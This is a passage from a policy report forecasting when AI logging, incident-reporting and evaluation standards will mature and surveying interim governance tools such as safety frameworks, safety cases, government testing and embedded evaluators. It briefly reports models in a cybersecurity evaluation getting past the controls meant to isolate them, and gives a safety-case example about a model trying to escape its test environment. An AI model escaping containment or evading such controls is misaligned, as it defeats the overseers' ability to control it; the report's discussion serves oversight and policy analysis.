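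The incident reporting estimates start from the OECD framework. In the seven health cases with dates for both milestones, the median wait from usable draft to stable version was about three and a half years, which would put a stable version in 2028. The estimate in the table is 2029 because nobody has yet begun a public trial of the framework's fields. The E2B and FHIR timelines would put the legal requirement in 2033 or 2034. The estimate is one or two years earlier because there are few developers and several governments already require reports. The range extends much later to allow for the slower cases.

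For logging, the planned publication of ISO/IEC 24970 in 2027 supports an early date for a stable version. The estimate adds a year because a general standard may not specify agents' logs in enough detail. In the forecast, majority use comes before a legal requirement because companies have their own reasons to adopt a common format. Comparable use comes last because hospitals' access logs have not reached that stage in 30 years, and AI agents' logs contain more sensitive material.

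If evaluation standards follow the same intervals, counted from the 2026 guidance, they will reach a stable version around 2030 and become a legal requirement around 2035. The small number of developers would justify earlier dates, but the unsettled science roughly cancels this out.

The estimates for comparable use are the weakest, because no health case fully reached that milestone. They are based on the assumption that incident reports will reach it about five years after the legal requirement. This seems possible because E2B partly reached the milestone soon after becoming compulsory.

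The next table shows which assumptions would change the estimates most.

| Assumption | Estimates affected | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| A serious accident occurs and investigators cannot explain it because records are missing | Legal requirement for logging and incident reporting | 2 to 4 years earlier |
| A large government buyer makes one format a condition of sale | Majority use | 1 to 3 years earlier |
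| Congress blocks new state duties without setting a federal format | Legal requirement for incident reporting | 1 to 3 years later |
| Legislators extend reporting duties to thousands of businesses that use AI | Majority and comparable use of incident reports | 3 to 6 years later |
| New kinds of tests keep requiring new procedures | Stable version for evaluation | 2 to 5 years later |

The effect of a government buyer is similar in size to that of HITECH, which may have advanced adoption at independent hospitals by a year and a half. The effect of congressional action is limited because the EU could still require a format. These effects can't simply be added together. For example, an accident might persuade Congress to set a federal format, and a rushed format could delay comparable use even if it brought the legal requirement forward.

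Some of these estimates can be tested by the end of 2028. If ISO and the IEC have not published the logging standard by then, or if no regulator has tried a detailed incident form, the later dates in those columns should be postponed. If several developers agree on a shared format for test results in 2027, the estimates for evaluation are probably too late.

### Published forecasts

Wasi and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose a "nutrition label" for AI systems, a machine-readable file describing a system's purpose, training data, test results, fairness, energy use and monitoring. They expect large public buyers, such as the US Department of Defense, to begin requiring these files within one or two years. Cloud companies would settle on one schema in about three years, and ISO and the IEC might approve it in four or five. Counted from 2026, these steps would come by 2028, around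 2029, and in 2030 or 2031.

The last of these dates is plausible under ISO's time limits, since the committee could start from an industry format. Wasi and colleagues also treat ISO approval as optional, because companies could use the format without it, as hospitals did with HL7's Version 2 before its formal approval.

The paper's historical comparisons are less helpful to its case, because two of them took longer than its own timeline. Wasi and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which took six years from proposal to enforcement, and ISO 27001, an information security standard that took roughly a decade after 2005 to become widely adopted. They also cite a better precedent, the software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program. It spread through a US executive order and purchasing rules, without a treaty.

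The first step depends on governments agreeing on what to require. A government buyer can require a file within a year, but if the US and the EU ask for different fields, suppliers will have to produce two versions. The second step assumes that cloud companies would rather share a schema than keep their own. Large vendors joined HL7 after smaller competitors began using its standard to win customers, so competition may matter as much as the savings on paperwork.

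Wasi and colleagues also write that purchasing cycles and formal approval, "not model development speed", limit how fast governance standards develop. This is true of a file format, but it conflicts with their call for more research into evaluation. A company can fill in a field for test results before anyone knows how to measure the behaviour, but the number in that field will mean little. Their format also lets companies choose which fairness measure to report, as long as they explain the choice, so two companies could follow it and publish results that nobody can compare. The paper's timeline is a reasonable optimistic case for the milestones up to majority use, but it does not extend to comparable use.

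Faveri and colleagues set out a five-year roadmap for the public sector in their November 2025 report for CEIMIA, a Canadian centre for AI expertise. It has four overlapping phases:

- months 1 to 18: building foundations and early standards
- months 12 to 36: developing flexible frameworks and running pilots
- months 24 to 48: setting up systems for trust and verification
- months 36 to 60: integrating and expanding across borders

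The roadmap is a plan, not a prediction. If governments had begun when the report appeared, it would run until November 2030. Overlapping the phases is sensible, because FHIR's developers also tested drafts while still writing them. The timing of the first phase is the most doubtful. Eighteen months is long enough to choose existing standards or publish rough specifications, but an ordinary ISO project can take more than twice as long. Any delay would leave the pilots without a settled text to test.

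The final phase would also have to move unusually fast. Sixty months after FHIR's first draft, HL7 was between its second and third trial releases, and the first stable version was more than two years away.

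## What governance can use before the standards mature

By this report's estimates, regulators will probably not be able to compare AI records across companies before the late 2030s. Until then, rules for advanced AI have to work with records that differ from company to company, and many can. An inspector can check whether a company kept its own promises without seeing another company's records, and one laboratory can compare two models by running the same test on both. Measures fail if they depend on counting or ranking these records across companies.

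### The Code of Practice and common specifications

Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can rely on the EU's Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard exists. A developer that does not sign the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, so signing saves a company from devising its own method. Authorities would have to presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies, but they do not have to presume this of a company that signs the code.

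The code works without comparable records. Signatories to its safety chapter write their own safety framework and a report on each model, and the Commission's AI Office checks each company's conduct against them. Because developers can use quite different tests to satisfy the code, these reports are a poor guide to which model is riskier. But the AI Office reads all of them, can ask for missing information and can evaluate a model itself. If it asks every developer the same follow-up questions, the answers will start to become comparable, and the questions would make a good first draft of a schema.

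The Commission can also write technical rules itself, called common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. It can write them for high-risk systems if the standards bodies miss their deadline and it does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, but the Commission can hardly argue that it expects no suitable standard while JTC 21 is trying to finish the drafts. As of October 2026, the Commission could not use this power for general-purpose models, because it must first request a harmonised standard and had not done so.

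Companies might also have to adapt twice, because the Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject. Basing the specification on the committee's latest draft would reduce the extra work. A backup power is also less useful when the agency that holds it is slow to act, as HHS's delays over claims attachments showed.

### Safety frameworks and safety cases

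A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results would concern it and how it would respond. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them for breaking it. An official needs only the framework and the company's records to enforce this. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit both California's law and the EU code, so one document can serve both governments before they agree on a format.

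*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks were more specific about frontier AI, with capability thresholds and triggers for new tests. But they often left out how the company defined risk, why it had chosen a threshold, and how test results translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards covered those points but were abstract and not written for frontier AI. Coverage also varies between frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internally used models only in some cases, although the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing.

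Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was replacing its safety rules, which it admitted were outdated, as its models reached the "critical" threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI also tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of that kind, so the change may well have been an improvement. Outsiders can judge such a change only if they have both versions and the company's reasons. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

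A safety case is more demanding than a framework. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. Its safety case might contain these parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot reach systems outside the test |
| Evidence | Another strong model spent a week trying to escape from the same environment and failed |
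| Assumption | The model under test is not much better at escaping than that one |
| Fallback | Staff can stop the model within a minute |

A reviewer can challenge each part without knowing how any other company runs its tests. The example resembles what went wrong before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had its strongest models continually testing its containment and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which an inspector could check by timing it.

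The company still chooses the evidence, and a persuasive document can rest on a bad assumption, such as the one in the third row of the table. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. A regulator can guard against wishful arguments by having a second team try to refute them and filing that team's objections with the case.

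### Testing by government institutes

A government institute that tests every leading model the same way gets comparable results without waiting for a standard. It can settle ambiguities itself, as the Medicare contractor did with electronic attachments. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give its evaluators access to models before and after release, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026).

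Only people who can see these results can compare them. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed its framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but had no plans to publish it. The public therefore cannot tell how hard a test a model passed, or whether two companies faced the same test.

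The government has good reason to withhold test questions and sensitive findings, but little reason to withhold the procedure, the model's version or the number of attempts it had.

A developer can also refuse to sign or renew an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing instead. Legislators could require developers to give an institute access without waiting for a test standard, as long as they did not also set a pass mark.

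### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An evaluator who works inside a company can read its logs in the company's own format and ask an engineer what an unfamiliar field means. Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access in September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, audits, limits on self-improving AI, and the pace of frontier development.

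OpenAI has started a pilot of embedded assessments with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, imposing cooling-off periods and deciding when evaluators may publish. These protocols address some obvious threats to the evaluators' independence, but OpenAI wrote the terms and can end the pilot. A law could make access compulsory and give a public body the final say in disputes.

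Without a law, developers have only promised to check themselves. On 29 September six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei writes that it also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

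Evaluators at different companies can also reach conclusions that can't be compared. It would help if some evaluators worked with more than one company. METR takes part in OpenAI's pilot and has reviewed Anthropic's risk report, so its staff may be among the first to notice if the two companies use the same term differently. Regulators could ask evaluators to report such differences, which would help a standards committee without revealing trade secrets.

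Under another of Amodei's proposals, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With this kind of oversight, an evaluator can judge whether a model is much stronger than the same company's last one if the company ran the same tests on both. But applying the rule evenly across companies is harder. Without common tests, one company might have to wait after a modest improvement while another carried on after a large one.

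### Raw logs and plain-language reports

The simplest duty is to keep the original logs in any form an investigator can read. Hospitals' access logs have worked this way since 2005, and each hospital can use its own logs, although logs from different hospitals are hard to combine. The nearest AI equivalent is the AI Act's requirement to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, which the EU has postponed.

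A log is readable if an outsider can understand it. An outsider can understand the line `approval user=ortiz decision=yes`, but would need a key to understand another company's `evt=7 u=2291 s=1`, and the engineer who knew the codes may have left. Each company should therefore have to keep a dated list of its fields and codes with the logs. This takes far less work than adopting a common format, and an inspector can test it by asking the company to explain one past task from its logs.

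A company can still comply while recording very little, so the duty has to specify a few facts that every log must contain. Raw logs also hold more personal data than summaries do, so companies could be allowed to delete the full text sooner than the rest of the log, unless a regulator orders them to preserve it after an incident.

Governments can also use plain-language incident reports before the standards mature, because an official can read one and decide whether to act. Fixed deadlines, such as California's 15 days, make late reports easy to identify once the regulator knows when the reporting period began. FDA's web form for drug reactions shows how an agency can add some structure without making small companies build new software. In emergencies, governments can use even less formal channels, such as phone calls, which need no standard data format. Amodei mentions that the White House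 has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

Free text is a poor basis for statistics, and companies can describe an incident vaguely. A regulator can send back a vague report with questions, and its staff can code reports into categories later if the originals contain the facts.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

A large customer can set its own format and make suppliers use it. Software bills of materials spread this way in the United States. In a December 2025 memorandum, the White House told federal agencies to obtain documents from their language model suppliers, such as model cards, which summarise a model's uses and limits. The memorandum's main purpose was to enforce the administration's policy on ideological bias, but buyers could ask for safety records through the same contracts.

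A buyer can put the same questions to every bidder and run its own tests before the whole industry agrees on a standard. But if each buyer asks different questions, suppliers have to answer them all, which is easier for a large company. Agencies could reduce this work by sharing one questionnaire and publishing it for private buyers to copy. Procurement requirements also do not cover a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

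Courts decide liability one case at a time, so they can assess a company's records without a common format. The EU's new product liability directive gives companies a reason to keep good logs. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. Courts act only after someone has suffered harm and sued, but the prospect of losing a case may change what companies record beforehand. The directive does not cover purely financial losses.

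Insurance depends more on comparable records. To set a price, an insurer wants to know how often similar systems have failed and how much the failures cost, which it cannot learn from logs and reports that do not match. In the meantime, it can use questionnaires, inspections and low limits on cover, or refuse to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers that offer cover could ask policyholders for logs and incident details, and their claims files would slowly become a source of data on losses.

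### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives six countries and ten companies. Both lists omit the United States, China, Google and Meta.

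Several of the Call's promises would help make records comparable. The signatories agreed to develop common technical standards for evaluation, publish non-sensitive results in a standardised format, create a shared public repository and work towards a common classification of incidents. The standardised format does not exist yet. The international network of AI institutes, which the Call names as a place for this work, has published guidance but no schema.

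Other promises could take effect immediately. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training, and governments committed to confidential channels for whistleblowers. An inspector can test a shutdown mechanism at one company, and a whistleblower can reveal an incident that the company never reported.

None of the Call's promises has a deadline. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which is weaker than the mandatory testing that 21 leaders had called for in September. The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. A defender could argue that the looser text attracted companies that would have refused a strict one. They could add that deadlines do not guarantee results, since HHS missed its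 2014 attachment deadline by 12 years.

That history is a good argument against setting an early date for a finished standard, but not against setting one for tasks the signatories can already do. They could have promised to publish their first test results by mid-2027 in whatever format they had, along with the model's version and the test settings. Anyone using the repository could then see where the formats differ.

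### Two practices from US health care

Regulations name a particular version of a standard, and replacing it usually takes a new rule. ONC has dealt with outdated standards through its Standards Version Advancement Process, which it created in the 2020 rule that made FHIR compulsory for certified developers. ONC takes public comments on newer versions and publishes a list of those it approves. Certified developers can then adopt an approved version voluntarily, after notifying their certifier and customers. In 2022, ONC approved the second version of its core list of patient data for voluntary use, while the first was still the legal minimum.

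California could do something similar with incident reports. The four items in its law would remain the minimum, and the state would approve a fuller form that developers could choose to use. Officials would then receive two kinds of report. This need not cause trouble if they can derive all four items from the fuller form, as software can derive R2's single seriousness flag from R3's separate ones.

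Few developers may volunteer, because a fuller form takes longer to fill out and mainly helps the regulator. In return, agencies in California, New York and the EU could accept the same form, so that a developer could write one report instead of the three it writes now.

Health regulators have also kept a legal duty in place while delaying the penalties. Insurers and health care providers had to switch to upgraded electronic transactions in January 2012. CMS kept that date but said it would not enforce it for three months, then extended this to the end of June. Organisations still had to work on the switch, and those that were ready could go ahead. The EU similarly gave developers of general-purpose models duties a year before the Commission could fine them. For high-risk systems it postponed the duties themselves, so the Act will not oblige companies to keep logs in the meantime.

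Some companies will act as if they have no duties during a period without fines. Regulators can reduce this risk by setting a fixed end date and forgiving only mistakes that a company can correct later. A developer can convert a report from the wrong format, so a regulator loses little by forgiving that error. Penalties for deleting logs should apply from the first day because the developer cannot restore deleted logs.

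### Whether to impose duties now

Supporters of early duties argue that rules can improve with use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to agree on safeguards today and strengthen them as capabilities grow, so that the perfect does not become "the enemy of good". OpenAI has also backed Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, and says it will work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Drug reaction reports were on paper for decades before E2B, which supports part of this argument.

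Sceptics worry that companies will learn to satisfy the form of a requirement and neglect its purpose. Evidence from health care supports this worry: the SMART researchers found many errors in C-CDA documents despite federal certification. A certificate issued before anyone knows how to measure the property it describes could be worse than none, because buyers may trust it.

A related danger is that large firms will capture the standards. Wasi and colleagues warn that incumbents can turn standards into trade barriers by tying them to their own tools or making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. For this reason, OpenAI's support for early, industry-led standards deserves some caution. The laboratories that write the first format will probably choose fields their software already records, and have little incentive to add fields that would embarrass them. Wasi and colleagues recommend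 open formats, free reference software and public infrastructure. The contrast between HL7's Versions 2 and 3 suggests that simplicity also matters.

Bad formats can also last, as the slow moves away from HL7's Version 2 and R2 suggest. This is the sceptics' best argument. It applies to duties that make thousands of organisations build software around a particular format, but hardly to a duty to keep logs, admit an evaluator or telephone a regulator after an accident. The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of duty.

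Governments can therefore reasonably require records, access and prompt notice now, while keeping detailed formats provisional and pass marks out of the law until the measurements are stable. Each provisional format should have a version number and a date by which the regulator must renew or replace it. Legislators should be more cautious about extending these duties to every business that uses AI, because small firms would bear more of the burden.

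### Records that later standards could use

Raw logs with a dated key are the most useful records for a future standard, because researchers can extract new fields from them after a committee has decided what matters. Full transcripts of government tests are nearly as useful if the institute also keeps the settings and the software around the model. Incident reports are useful when they include enough detail for someone to reclassify the event.

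Safety cases mostly record arguments, which are hard to convert into data, though the test results behind them can be valuable. Evaluators' notes, procurement files and insurance claims may contain good evidence, but confidentiality prevents it from being pooled. Contracts could let a public body receive selected facts from these records after a delay. Court files are a small and unrepresentative sample of failures, since most failures never lead to a lawsuit and companies settle many of the lawsuits that are filed.

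Each later column in the table adds to what regulators can already do.

| Governance task | What can support it now | At a stable version | At comparable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model is safe enough to release | Safety case, government tests and embedded evaluators | Tests that other laboratories can repeat | Common thresholds, if governments agree on the acceptable risk |
| Compare two models | One institute runs the same test on both | Several laboratories follow the same procedure | Analysts pool results from different laboratories |
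| Investigate one incident | Raw logs, field keys and interviews | Software that reads logs from several companies | Automatic searches for similar incidents elsewhere |
| Respond to an emergency | Plain-language notice within a fixed deadline | Automatic alerts with agreed fields | Alerts that every agency ranks by the same scale |
| Detect unreported incidents | Whistleblowers, embedded evaluators and spot checks of logs | Automatic checks for missing fields and reports | Comparison of incident rates, adjusted for use |
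| Find patterns across companies | Staff read and classify reports by hand | Software sorts new reports | Pooled statistics by cause, harm and severity |
| Penalise a company | Fines for deleted logs, late reports or a broken safety framework | Fines for failing to use the required format | Fines based on results that mean the same for every company |
| Buy an AI system | The buyer's own questions and tests | One file that serves many buyers | Direct comparison of suppliers' records |
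| Compensate and insure against harm | Court-ordered disclosure, and insurance with low limits | Clear expectations about which records a company should hold | Premiums based on pooled loss data |
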